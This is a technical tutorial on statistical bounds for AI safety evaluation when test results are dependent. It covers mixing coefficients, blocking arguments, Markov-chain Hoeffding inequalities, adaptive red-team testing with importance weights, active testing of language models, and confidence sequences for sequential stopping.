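Mixing coefficients measure how much the past reveals about the future across a gap of $k$ steps. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, define two of them:

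$$\beta(k) = \sup_n E\Big[\sup_A \big|P(A \mid \text{past up to } n) - P(A)\big|\Big], \qquad \varphi(k) = \sup_{n,A,B} \big|P(A \mid B) - P(A)\big|.$$

Here $A$ is any event from step $n+k$ onwards, and $B$ is any event up to step $n$. The coefficient $\beta(k)$ is the average, over possible pasts, of the largest change that a past makes to the probability of any future event. The coefficient $\varphi(k)$ uses the largest change over all pasts instead of the average, so $\beta(k) \le \varphi(k)$, as Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016) point out in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*. A sequence is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ falls to zero as the gap $k$ grows, and φ-mixing if $\varphi(k)$ does.

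The two coefficients can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose a system is always either working or failing, and its next state depends only on its current one. If it spends 1% of its time failing, $\varphi(k)$ is 50 times $\beta(k)$ at every gap $k$. This is because $\varphi(k)$ depends on the worst past, which is one that ends in the failing state, and such pasts have a weight of only 1% in $\beta(k)$.

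### Yu's blocking argument

Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, handled dependent sequences by comparing them with sequences of independent blocks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, set out the argument for a learning algorithm that chooses among many rules. It is simpler for one fixed system with scores of 0 or 1:

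1. Cut the $n$ steps into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ consecutive steps, so that $n = 2a\mu$. Put the odd-numbered blocks in one group and the even-numbered blocks in another. Within a group, neighbouring blocks are now $a$ steps apart.
2. The observed rate $\hat p$ is the average of the two groups' rates. If $\hat p$ misses $p$ by more than $t$, at least one group must miss by more than $t$. Stationarity makes both groups equally likely to miss, so the probability that $\hat p$ misses is at most twice the probability that the odd group does.
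3. Replace the odd blocks with independent copies that have the same distribution within each block. Each replacement changes the probability of a miss by at most $\beta(a)$. The first block can stay, so $\mu - 1$ replacements are enough.
4. The averages of the copied blocks are independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that their mean misses by more than $t$ to $2e^{-2\mu t^2}$.

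Together these steps give

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > t\big) \le 4e^{-2\mu t^2} + 2(\mu - 1)\beta(a).$$

The number of blocks per group replaces the number of steps $n$ in the exponent. Longer blocks make $\beta(a)$ smaller but leave fewer blocks. The second term does not depend on $t$, so widening the interval cannot reduce it.

Kuznetsov and Mohri correct a detail in Yu's result. The penalty of $\beta(a)$ per block is right for quantities that are never negative, such as the indicator of a miss used here. For a quantity that ranges from $-M$ to $M$, the penalty is $2M\beta(a)$ per block instead of $M\beta(a)$.

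### A chain with second eigenvalue 0.9

Suppose the two-state system, which is a Markov chain, switches state with probability 0.05 at every step. It then fails half the time, in runs that last 20 steps on average. The largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix is 1, as for every Markov chain, and the second is $\lambda = 1 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Scores $k$ steps apart have correlation $\lambda^k$, so for a long stream the variance formula gives

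$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1}\lambda^k\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The last factor is 19, so 10,000 steps give the precision of about 526 independent cases. An evaluator who assumes independence would report a 95% Hoeffding interval with a half-width of 0.014, which would contain the true rate in only about 47% of repetitions.

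With blocks of 100 steps, each group has 50 blocks. For this chain $\beta(k) = 0.5 \times 0.9^k$, so $\beta(100)$ is about 0.000013 and the second term of the blocking bound is 0.0013. The half-width is 0.21. Blocks of 50 give no bound, because the second term rises to 0.51, above the permitted 0.05. Blocks of 250 give a half-width of 0.33. Even the best length, about 80, gives a half-width of 0.19.

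An inequality designed for Markov chains does much better. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, prove that a stationary chain satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > t\big) \le 2\exp\Big(-2nt^2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big).$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with $n$ divided by 19, which gives a half-width of 0.059. The theorem covers chains with any number of states and any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. In general, $\lambda$ is the largest share of any quantity's standard deviation that the current state can predict one step ahead.

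Fan and colleagues also show that no factor smaller than $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ works for all chains. Their example keeps its current state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a new state at random. The two-state system above is such a chain, since a random draw changes its state half the time. For some other chains, the factor is larger than necessary. A system that almost always alternates between failing and working has a second eigenvalue near $-1$, and its failure rate averages out faster than it would if failures were independent. If the scoring rule is the same at every step, a sharper version of the theorem ignores negative eigenvalues and gives such a system the ordinary Hoeffding bound.

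### What each assumption buys

The table compares 95% half-widths for 10,000 steps of the two-state chain.

| Assumption | What the evaluator must know | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps (false here) | Nothing more | 0.014 |
| Stationary Markov chain | An upper bound on $\lambda$ | 0.059 |
| φ-mixing | The sum of all the $\varphi(k)$ | 0.136 |
| β-mixing, scoring one step in 100 | $\beta(100)$ | 0.136 |
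| β-mixing, blocks of 100 | $\beta(100)$ | 0.21 |

Scoring one step in 100 discards 99% of the data but still gives a tighter bound than the blocks. It leaves 100 almost independent scores, and the bound includes the term $99\beta(100)$ only once. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) describes this kind of thinning as the idea behind the block methods. Blocks do worse in this example partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for blocks in which every step fails or none does, so a block of 100 counts for no more than a single step. Splitting the blocks into two groups also halves their number.

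Blocks are more useful with an inequality that accounts for the variance of the block averages. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) combines blocking with one such inequality, Bernstein's. If the evaluator knew the true value of this variance, Bernstein's inequality would reduce the half-width in the example from 0.21 to about 0.10.

The φ-mixing bound comes from revealing the scores one at a time and tracking the expected final number of failures. Learning one score can change this expectation by at most 1 for the step itself, plus $2\varphi(k)$ for the step $k$ places later. In the example, $1 + 2\sum_k \varphi(k) = 10$. Each step therefore acts like an independent variable with range 10, so the interval is ten times as wide as under independence. The bound has no separate mixing term, so an evaluator can choose any confidence level. With β-mixing and blocks of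 100, the mixing term limits confidence to 99.87%, however wide the interval.

The Markov assumption gives the strongest guarantees, but it is also the hardest to satisfy. The state has to include everything that affects the future, such as the agent's context, its memory files and the condition of the computer it works on. The bound on $\lambda$ has to hold for that whole state, even if the evaluator only scores failures.

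Whether the agent starts in its stationary distribution matters less. A new agent usually starts in a working state, not one drawn at random from its long-run behaviour. Fan and colleagues account for this by multiplying the exponential in the bound by an extra factor. If the agent always starts in a state where it spends half its time in the long run, the factor is 2 and the half-width grows from 0.059 to 0.065. If it spends only a millionth of its time in the starting state, the half-width is 0.13.

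### Agents that never forget

A session that carries its full history may not mix at all. For example, suppose an algorithm repeatedly halves a number between 0 and 1, then adds either 0 or 1/2 depending on a coin flip. The influence of the starting value halves at every step, but the binary digits of the current number record every past flip, followed by the digits of the starting value, so $\beta(k)$ never falls. Similarly, two agents with different first messages will never have identical contexts as long as those messages remain in their transcripts.

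The scores may mix even if the transcripts do not. If the score in this example is the first binary digit, it is a new coin flip every time, so the scores are independent. The blocking argument uses only the scores, so the evaluator can assume mixing for them alone. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) instead measures convergence with a chosen class of functions, which can ignore digits too small to matter. With either approach, someone has to justify the claim that an early message stops affecting failures, and there is reason to doubt this for an agent that rereads its first instructions at every step.

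Permanent failures cause a different problem. Suppose an agent's configuration breaks with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step and stays broken, so that the agent eventually fails at every step. A log of the first 10,000 steps still has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state, but its stationary failure rate is 100%, so a bound for the stationary stream does not describe the agent's first weeks. If the agent could also lock itself into a permanently safe configuration, its long-run failure rate would depend on which happened first, and the effect of early steps would never fade.

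The average of one long run can also converge to the wrong value. Suppose an agent writes a plan into a memory file when it is first deployed and rereads the file before every step. Half of all deployments produce a careful plan, under which 1% of steps fail, and the other half produce a careless plan, under which 21% fail. Given the plan, steps fail independently. The failure rate over the population of deployments is 11%, but a run of 10,000 steps almost always gives a rate within one percentage point of either 1% or 21%. Extending the run to ten million steps would bring the rate closer to one of those two values, not to 11%.

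This stream is stationary, since any two stretches of the same length have the same distribution over deployments. But a long enough past reveals the plan, which changes the probability of a careless future from one half to either 0 or 1. So $\beta(k) = 1/2$ at every gap. With 50 blocks per group, the mixing term is 49, but the bound requires it to be below 0.05. The correlation between any two steps is 0.10, however far apart they are.

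Kuznetsov and Mohri use a process of this kind to show that a tighter bound would not remove the problem. Their process picks one of two labelled examples at the start and repeats it forever. They construct such a process for any learning algorithm that chooses from a rich enough set of rules. At arbitrarily large sample sizes, there is a probability of at least 1/8 that the algorithm's error rate, averaged over possible streams, is at least 50 percentage points above the best achievable.

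They distinguish this averaged error from the error on the path that occurred. In the example with plans, an operator who will keep one agent running needs that agent's own rate, 1% or 21%, and can estimate it well from the agent's log. A company about to deploy a thousand more agents needs the average rate of 11%. It can estimate this from 50 independent runs of 200 steps, which take as many steps in total as the long run. The clustered standard error then gives an interval of about ±3 percentage points for the average.

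If the agent occasionally rewrites its plan, the stream mixes, but perhaps too slowly for the bound to be useful. A two-state chain with $\lambda = 0.9999$ would need about ten million steps to match the half-width of 0.059 that the chain with $\lambda = 0.9$ reaches in 10,000.

### Estimating how fast a stream forgets

The log of the agent with a fixed plan does not show that its failure rate varies between deployments. The steps within one run are independent, so a test for correlation between neighbouring steps finds nothing. The same log could have come from a system with the same failure rate in every deployment. Mixing coefficients describe the distribution over all the streams that could have occurred, and one log is a single draw from it.

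McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, complained that learning theorists assumed known mixing coefficients and never tested the assumption. They proposed the first method for estimating the coefficients from a single stationary series. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011) applied the approach to simulated series and to recession indicators for developed economies. The estimates converge to the true values if the series is β-mixing. But Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, point out that the speed of convergence depends on the unknown coefficients, so the estimates have no usable error bound.

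Hsu and colleagues instead estimate the mixing time, which they define as the number of steps after which every event has a probability within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. For the two-state chain with $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixing time is seven steps. Their procedure is the first to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from one path without any other knowledge of the chain. It works for reversible chains with finitely many states, where reversible means that in the long run the chain moves between any two states equally often in each direction.

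They also prove that some estimation problems need long paths. Suppose the rarer state of a two-state chain has a long-run probability of at least 1 in 10,000. For any estimator based on 2,500 steps or fewer, there is a chain of this kind for which the estimate of $1 - |\lambda|$ is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. A path that short may never visit the rarer state, and then it gives no information about how long the system stays there.

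In safety evaluation, the rare state is often the one in which the system fails. If the steps are independent, a two-state system with no failures in 10,000 steps has a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the limit is 0.3%, because at a given failure rate, failures come in longer runs that start less often. With $\lambda = 0.99$ it is 3%, and with $\lambda = 0.999$ it is 27%. A log with no failures can't be used to estimate $\lambda$, so the estimate has to come from other evidence, as it does for the intraclass correlation of templates that never failed.

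When both states are common, $\lambda$ is easy to estimate. The example chain with a failure rate of one half switches about 500 times in 10,000 steps, which gives an estimate for $\lambda$ of about 0.9 ± 0.009. Using the upper end widens the Markov interval only from 0.059 to 0.062. This estimate relies on knowing that the chain has two states. For chains with $d$ states, Hsu and colleagues show that the path may have to visit every state many times, for a total of order $d\log(d)/(1-|\lambda|)$ steps. An agent whose state includes its transcript will visit almost no state twice.

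Some of this difficulty comes from the definition of mixing time, which uses the slowest starting state even if the system almost never enters it. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) estimates a gentler quantity, the number of steps until $\beta(k)$ falls below a chosen threshold $\xi$. This counts each starting state in proportion to how often it occurs. But Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, prove that it can be expensive to estimate too. To locate the threshold to within a relative error $\epsilon$, an estimator that has to work for every chain needs a path whose length grows in proportion to

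$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{(\xi\epsilon)^2},$$

where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the ordinary mixing time.

One of their hard cases has a state made of $k$ plus or minus signs. Each step removes the oldest sign and adds a new one, which matches the removed sign slightly more than half the time. Signs fewer than $k$ steps apart are independent, so the only dependence is weak and at lags of $k$ steps or more. Two such chains can have mixing coefficients on opposite sides of the threshold but differ only slightly in how often the signs match. An agent that consults its notes from 1,000 steps ago could behave similarly.

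For blocks of 100 in a log of 10,000 steps, the blocking bound needs $\beta(100)$ to be below about 0.0005. With $\xi = 0.0005$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the formula gives 64 million mixing times, while the log of the two-state chain is about 1,400 mixing times long. The constant in Judd and Esposito's lower bound is tiny, so the theorem does not prove that any particular log is too short. However, the path length known to be sufficient grows at the same rate, with a much larger constant. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for a general chain would therefore need far more data to check the mixing assumption than to estimate the failure rate.

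Hsu and colleagues note that estimating the mixing time becomes much easier with a reset device, which can restart the chain from any chosen state. This is possible when testing an AI agent, but not with a deployment log. An evaluator who can save an agent together with its environment can restore the same state many times and measure how long the copies' failure rates differ from those of agents started in other states. However, the same evaluator can usually also start independent sessions, which do not require mixing.

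A bound by Maurer makes the choice of mixing time less important. Let $\tau$ be a gap after which the stream has nearly forgotten its past. In the usual bounds, the amount of data needed is proportional to $\tau$, while in Maurer's bound $\tau$ is only subtracted from $n$. The bound uses the highest harm score in the log instead of the average, so it suits logs without failures. It also assumes that similar inputs get similar harm scores. The probability that a new input scores much worse than anything in the log is then at most

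$$2G + \varphi(\tau) + \frac{e\ln(1/\delta)}{n-\tau},$$

where $G$ is the share of steps whose input was unlike every input at least $\tau$ steps earlier. Suppose 1% of the inputs in a clean log of 10,000 steps were new in this sense, with $\tau = 100$. For the mixing coefficients of the example chain, the limit is 2.1%. If $G$ stayed the same, raising $\tau$ to 1,000 would hardly change it.

The evaluator can compute $G$ from the log, but it will be large if users keep sending new kinds of requests. The assumption about similar inputs is also doubtful for language models. A jailbreak may differ from a refused request by only a few words, so a distance based on wording would place a harmful case close to a harmless one.

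### When the failure rate changes over time

Few deployment logs are stationary, because developers update models, users change their habits, and attackers find new methods. The blocking argument still works in part. If the expected failure rate varies from step to step, the evaluator can compare each group of blocks with its own expected rate. The resulting interval covers $\bar p$, the average expected failure rate over the period of the log, but not the failure rate after the log ends.

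Kuznetsov and Mohri bridge this gap with a term they call the discrepancy. For a single system, the discrepancy between two times is the difference between its expected failure rates at those times. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate at the future time of interest, then

$$|\hat p - p_{\text{new}}| \le |\hat p - \bar p| + |\bar p - p_{\text{new}}|.$$

Blocking limits the first part, and more data from the same period cannot reduce the second.

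Suppose an update after 6,000 of 10,000 steps raised the failure rate from 2% to 6%, where it will stay. The average over the log is 3.6%, which is 2.4 percentage points below the current rate, and this gap is the second part of the error. With blocks of 100 and the same mixing coefficients as before, the total error is at most 0.21 + 0.024, or about 0.23. Using only the 4,000 steps since the update removes the second part but leaves only 20 blocks per group, which makes the half-width 0.33. Keeping the old data therefore gives the better guarantee. If the rate had risen from 2% to 40%, the total would be 0.44 and the evaluator should discard the old data. In practice, the evaluator does not know these rates and has to use other evidence to bound the change.

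Some kinds of change are easier to handle. Kuznetsov and Mohri give bounds for processes that converge to a stationary distribution, for which the discrepancy fades over time. Fan and colleagues allow the chain's transition rule to change at every step if every version has the same stationary distribution and a $\lambda$ below a common limit. Their theorem could cover an update that shortens runs of failures, but not one that makes failures rarer.

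Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models change as a Markov chain that switches between calm and crisis periods. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the failure rates in calm and crisis, $\pi$ the share of crisis in the existing data, and $\pi'$ its share in the future. The change in the failure rate is exactly

$$(\pi' - \pi)(R_1 - R_0).$$

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of requests in normal periods and 21% during organised attacks. If attacks make up 5% of the log, the measured failure rate is 2%. If they make up 30% of next month's traffic, the rate will be 7%. The rate does not change if the share of attacks stays the same or if attacks do not affect the failure rate. If the log contains no attacks, the failure rate during attacks, $R_1$, is unknown, and collecting more data from normal periods will not help estimate it.

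Poudel also derives an effective sample size from $\lambda$. For 10,000 steps of the two-state chain, the formula gives 100 blocks of 100 steps. But the blocks have no gaps between them, so Yu's argument supports an effective sample size of only 50.

Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. In each of 84 windows, Poudel trained models on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A penalty based on the actual share of crisis days in the test period had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in error. Much of this agreement arises because Poudel calculated the change in error from the same difference in crisis shares that appears in the penalty, so the two would tend to rise together in almost any data. The confidence interval of 0.635 to 0.801 is probably also too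 narrow, because it treats the windows as independent, although a worldwide crisis affects many indices in the same years.

The more useful result is that forecasting failed. When Poudel replaced the actual future share with an estimate from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.084, and its confidence interval included zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, so the difficulty was predicting how many crisis days would come. Eight years of prices contain thousands of days but few changes between calm and crisis. An operator who has logged millions of requests but only two organised attacks has the same problem. Instead of forecasting how common attacks will be, the operator could report separate failure rates for normal traffic and for attacks, so that readers can apply their own forecast.

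## Tests chosen or stopped in the light of earlier results

A red-teamer who finds a weakness usually aims more tests at it, and an evaluator with a limited budget may stop as soon as the result looks clear. In both cases the scores are dependent, even if the system keeps no memory between tests. Mixing bounds do not help, because a discovery at test 10 can influence every later test. Another kind of bound holds however long the influence lasts, but it limits a different failure rate.

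### A bound without mixing

Let $X_t$ be 1 if the system fails on test $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the probability of that failure given everything that happened in the first $t-1$ tests. Then $D_t = X_t - p_t$ is a martingale difference, meaning its expected value is zero whatever happened earlier. For example, if the probability of failure given the history is 30%, $D_t$ is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7.

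Without independence, we cannot split the expectation in Hoeffding's proof into separate factors all at once. With martingale differences, we can instead remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last. Once we know the first $n-1$ tests, $D_n$ is the only random quantity left. It has mean zero and lies between $-p_n$ and $1-p_n$, an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$E\big[e^{\lambda D_n} \mid \text{first } n-1 \text{ tests}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

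This limit is the same for every history, so we can take it outside the expectation and repeat the step for test $n-1$, and so on:

$$E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\lambda D_t}\Big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}\,E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} e^{\lambda D_t}\Big] \le \dots \le e^{n\lambda^2/8}.$$

Independent cases have exactly the same limit. Markov's inequality and the best choice of $\lambda$ then give the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for 0/1 scores:

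$$P\big(|\hat p - \bar p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t.$$

For 1,000 tests the 95% half-width is 0.043, the same as for 1,000 independent cases.

### The failure rate along the tester's path

The bound limits the distance from $\hat p$ to $\bar p$, the average over the tests of each one's failure probability given the earlier results. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, estimate the same kind of average and point out that the tests need not be independent or share a common mean. $\bar p$ equals the population failure rate $p$ if every test is a fresh draw from the target population, but it can be far from $p$ if the tester uses earlier results to choose later tests.

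Suppose a system fails half the time on one kind of request, which makes up 4% of the target population, and never fails on the rest. The population failure rate is then 2%. A few early failures reveal this kind of request to the tester, who then runs 1,000 tests, each with a 60% chance of using it. Each test fails with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$. If 300 tests fail, the interval runs from 26% to 34%. This is correct for the path average of 30%, but the population rate is 15 times lower, and more tests chosen the same way would only narrow the interval around 30%.

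The same problem can arise when no tester is choosing the tests, as in the two-state system from the previous section, which switches between working and failing with probability 0.05 per step. The failure probability $p_t$ is 5% after a working step and 95% after a failing one. Over 10,000 steps, the observed failure rate is within 0.014 of the average of $p_t$ with 95% confidence. But that average itself depends on how many failures occurred during those steps, so the narrow interval does not bound the long-run failure rate.

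The bound adds no information when the tester writes an exact prompt and the system always answers it in the same way, because each $p_t$ is then 0 or 1 and $\bar p$ is the observed rate. It becomes informative when the tester chooses only a kind of request and draws a prompt of that kind at random.

### Recovering the population rate

A tester who chooses at random, with known probabilities, can correct for the steering. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of requests of kind $x$ in the target population, and let $q_t(x)$ be the probability of choosing that kind at test $t$, which may depend on all the earlier results. Give a failure on kind $x$ the weight $\pi(x)/q_t(x)$. If the system fails on kind $x$ with probability $f(x)$, the expected weighted score is

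$$\sum_x q_t(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q_t(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x \pi(x) f(x) = p.$$

The selection probabilities cancel, so every weighted score has mean $p$ no matter how the tester adapts. In the example, each failure on the weak kind has weight $0.04/0.6 = 1/15$, so the 300 failures count as 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Here the steering even makes the estimate more precise, because most of the tests went where the failures were. The standard error is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 random draws.

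Steering in the wrong direction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the system also fails on 10% of a third kind of request, which makes up 10% of the population, so that the population rate is 3%. The tester does not suspect this kind and gives it only a 0.5% chance per test. Each failure on it has weight $0.10/0.005 = 20$, which adds two percentage points to an estimate from 1,000 tests. With probability 61%, the tests contain no such failure and the estimate stays near 2%. The standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 0.54 for random draws. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of request that the tester never tries.

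The tester can keep the weights small by drawing some of the tests directly from the target population. If each test has a 50% chance of being such a draw, no weight exceeds 2. Human red-teamers rarely know how likely they were to choose a given prompt, so they usually cannot use this method. For them, the safe choice is still to count the whole campaign as one trial.

### Active testing of language models

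Active testing uses the same idea to save money. The evaluator chooses the most informative questions and then weights the results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use the records of earlier models to predict the probability $\hat p_j$ that a new model answers question $j$ correctly. They would ideally choose questions in proportion to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, which favours those the model gets right about half the time. After asking question $i$ and scoring the answer $z_i$ as 0 or 1, they estimate accuracy on the bank of $N$ questions as

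$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j + \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{z_i - \hat p_i}{q_t(i)},$$

and average these estimates over all queries. Poor predictions increase the variance but cause no bias. On two benchmark suites, the method needed up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. The interval covers accuracy on the fixed question bank, not on a wider population of questions.

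It is also only a large-sample approximation. Wu and colleagues reserve 5% of the selection probability for uniform draws, so a single answer can move an estimate by up to 20. With 1,200 queries, they calculate an Azuma–Hoeffding half-width of 1.57, which is useless for an accuracy between 0 and 1, whereas uniform sampling would give 0.039. The interval is so wide because the inequality allows for the largest possible weight at every step, even if such weights almost never occur.

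Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used active testing to reduce the number of labels needed to measure a model's average loss on text classification. A second, often smaller, model predicts which texts will have high loss, and the tester is more likely to label those. This would bias a plain average of the losses, so the researchers weight each loss to correct for the bias and to account for sampling without replacement. The estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

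The method failed when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model guided its own evaluation on movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled, and removing high-loss sentences solved the problem. The model probably predicted the right answers for the mislabelled sentences with confidence, so their expected loss was low and the tester rarely chose them. When one was chosen, it had a large loss and a large weight, like the unsuspected failures in the example above. The 7-billion-parameter version worked well as a guide in the same setting.

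*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends unbiased active testing from classification to generated text, without training a separate model to choose the questions.

### Looking at the results before the end

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage at one sample size, fixed in advance. An evaluator who recalculates it after every batch, and stops when it excludes some value, has many chances to be wrong. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the error rates for comparing two equally good treatments at the 5% level:

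| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a false difference | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

The error rate grows slowly because successive looks share most of their data, but with unlimited looks it reaches 100%.

Safety tests have the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. Suppose the evaluator starts with 299 tests and extends to 473 and then 628 whenever there are too many failures to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three points.

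*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach, in which the stopping rule does not matter because the conclusion depends only on the data and the prior. But the stopping rule still affects coverage. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% reaches 95% after 298 tests with no failures, 472 with one, or 627 with two. If testing could stop at any of these points, a borderline system, whose failure rate is exactly 1%, would pass 9.4% of the time. The Bayesian probability is correct on average over failure rates drawn from the prior, but not for each rate. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that adaptive selection of test items may invalidate its stopping decisions.

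### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with a guarantee for all of them together:

$$P\big(|\hat p_t - \bar p_t| \le w_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $\hat p_t$ and $\bar p_t$ are the observed rate and the path average after $t$ tests. The evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason, or continue past a planned stopping point.

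We can build a simple confidence sequence by dividing the permitted error probability among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests causal claims about the inner workings of models, allows an error probability of $6\alpha/(\pi^2t^2)$ at test $t$. These probabilities add up to $\alpha$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval's width at each test.

Howard and colleagues get narrower intervals by treating all the looks together. Consider

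$$M_t = \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t} D_i - \frac{t\lambda^2}{8}\Big),$$

which starts at 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, its expected next value is never higher than its current value, so it behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. Ville's inequality limits the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Otherwise, a gambler could start with 1, stop on reaching $1/\alpha$, and leave with more than 1 on average.

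Averaging $M_t$ over a normal distribution of values for $\lambda$ gives a formula for the half-width:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{2t}\sqrt{(t+r)\,\ln\frac{t+r}{\alpha^2 r}}.$$

The evaluator has to choose $r$ before the test begins. For 95% confidence, $r = n_0/8.2$ gives the narrowest interval at $n_0$ tests. The table uses $n_0 = 1{,}000$, so $r$ is about 122.

| Tests | Fixed-size normal interval, at a rate of 50% | Fixed-size Hoeffding | Howard and colleagues' formula | Dividing the error over sample sizes |
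|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.034 |

Allowing testing to stop at any time makes the interval only 12% wider than Hoeffding's at the planned sample size. The increase is larger when the sample size is far from the planned one, especially when it is smaller.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this formula gives the same half-width however rare failures are. Howard and colleagues also give a version that uses the observed variance. For 100 failures in 10,000 tests, its half-width is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the formula above.

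### Betting against a failure rate

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) turns the gambling analogy into a method. For every candidate failure rate $m$, the evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each test at odds that would be fair if the rate were $m$. The size of each bet can depend on all earlier results. If the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ (20 for 95% confidence), the evaluator rules out $m$. In the paper's simulations, this gave much narrower intervals than methods based on Hoeffding's inequality.

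Suppose $m = 1\%$ and an evaluator bets that the system will pass each test. At fair odds, a stake of 1 wins $0.01/0.99$ if the system passes and is lost if it fails. An evaluator who starts with 1 and stakes everything each time multiplies the money by $1/0.99$ with each pass, so it reaches 20 after 299 passes in a row. A test of fixed size also needs 299 passes, but with this betting strategy a single failure leaves the evaluator with nothing to bet on later tests.

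Staking only half the money each time is safer, because a failure then only halves the money, and 138 more clean tests make up the loss. The evaluator needs 595 tests if the system never fails, but the system can also pass after 734 tests with one failure or 872 with two. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the evaluator checks.

The observed failure rate is still biased when the evaluator stops on a good result. In this example, the observed rate at the stopping point is always below 0.73%, even if the true rate is 1%.

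*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies this kind of test to the reliability of multi-agent systems, and stresses that it needs no independence assumption. It does need an assumption about the failure probability given earlier results. If that probability changes from test to test, reaching 20 rules out only the claim that it was at least $m$ every time, and its average over the tests run could still be above $m$.

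Test cases that share a template or session are dependent, so the evaluator should treat all the cases from one template or session as a single bet. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand financial charts, calculates its sequential guarantee from independent episodes for this reason. Shuffling the questions would not remove the dependence within an episode.

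### Savings and failures in recent evaluations

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, replayed the results of 206 vision-language models on 14,400 questions, stopping once the confidence interval was narrow enough. They used a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of checks in advance and applies the same threshold at each check, which is stricter than the threshold for a single test. Stopping at ±2.5 percentage points took 20% of the questions, and stopping at ±1.5 points took about half.

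In comparisons between pairs of models, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the models differed by more than two points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions distinguished only 55% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential method, which could use more questions for close pairs.

The method assumes independent questions, but one of the datasets, HallusionBench, has 1,129 questions about only 346 images. Questions about the same image are probably correlated, and stopping early does not correct for this. Arviv and colleagues also made no correction for comparing many pairs. Howard and colleagues point out that methods of this type give narrower intervals than confidence sequences but rely on large-sample approximations and do not allow continuous monitoring.

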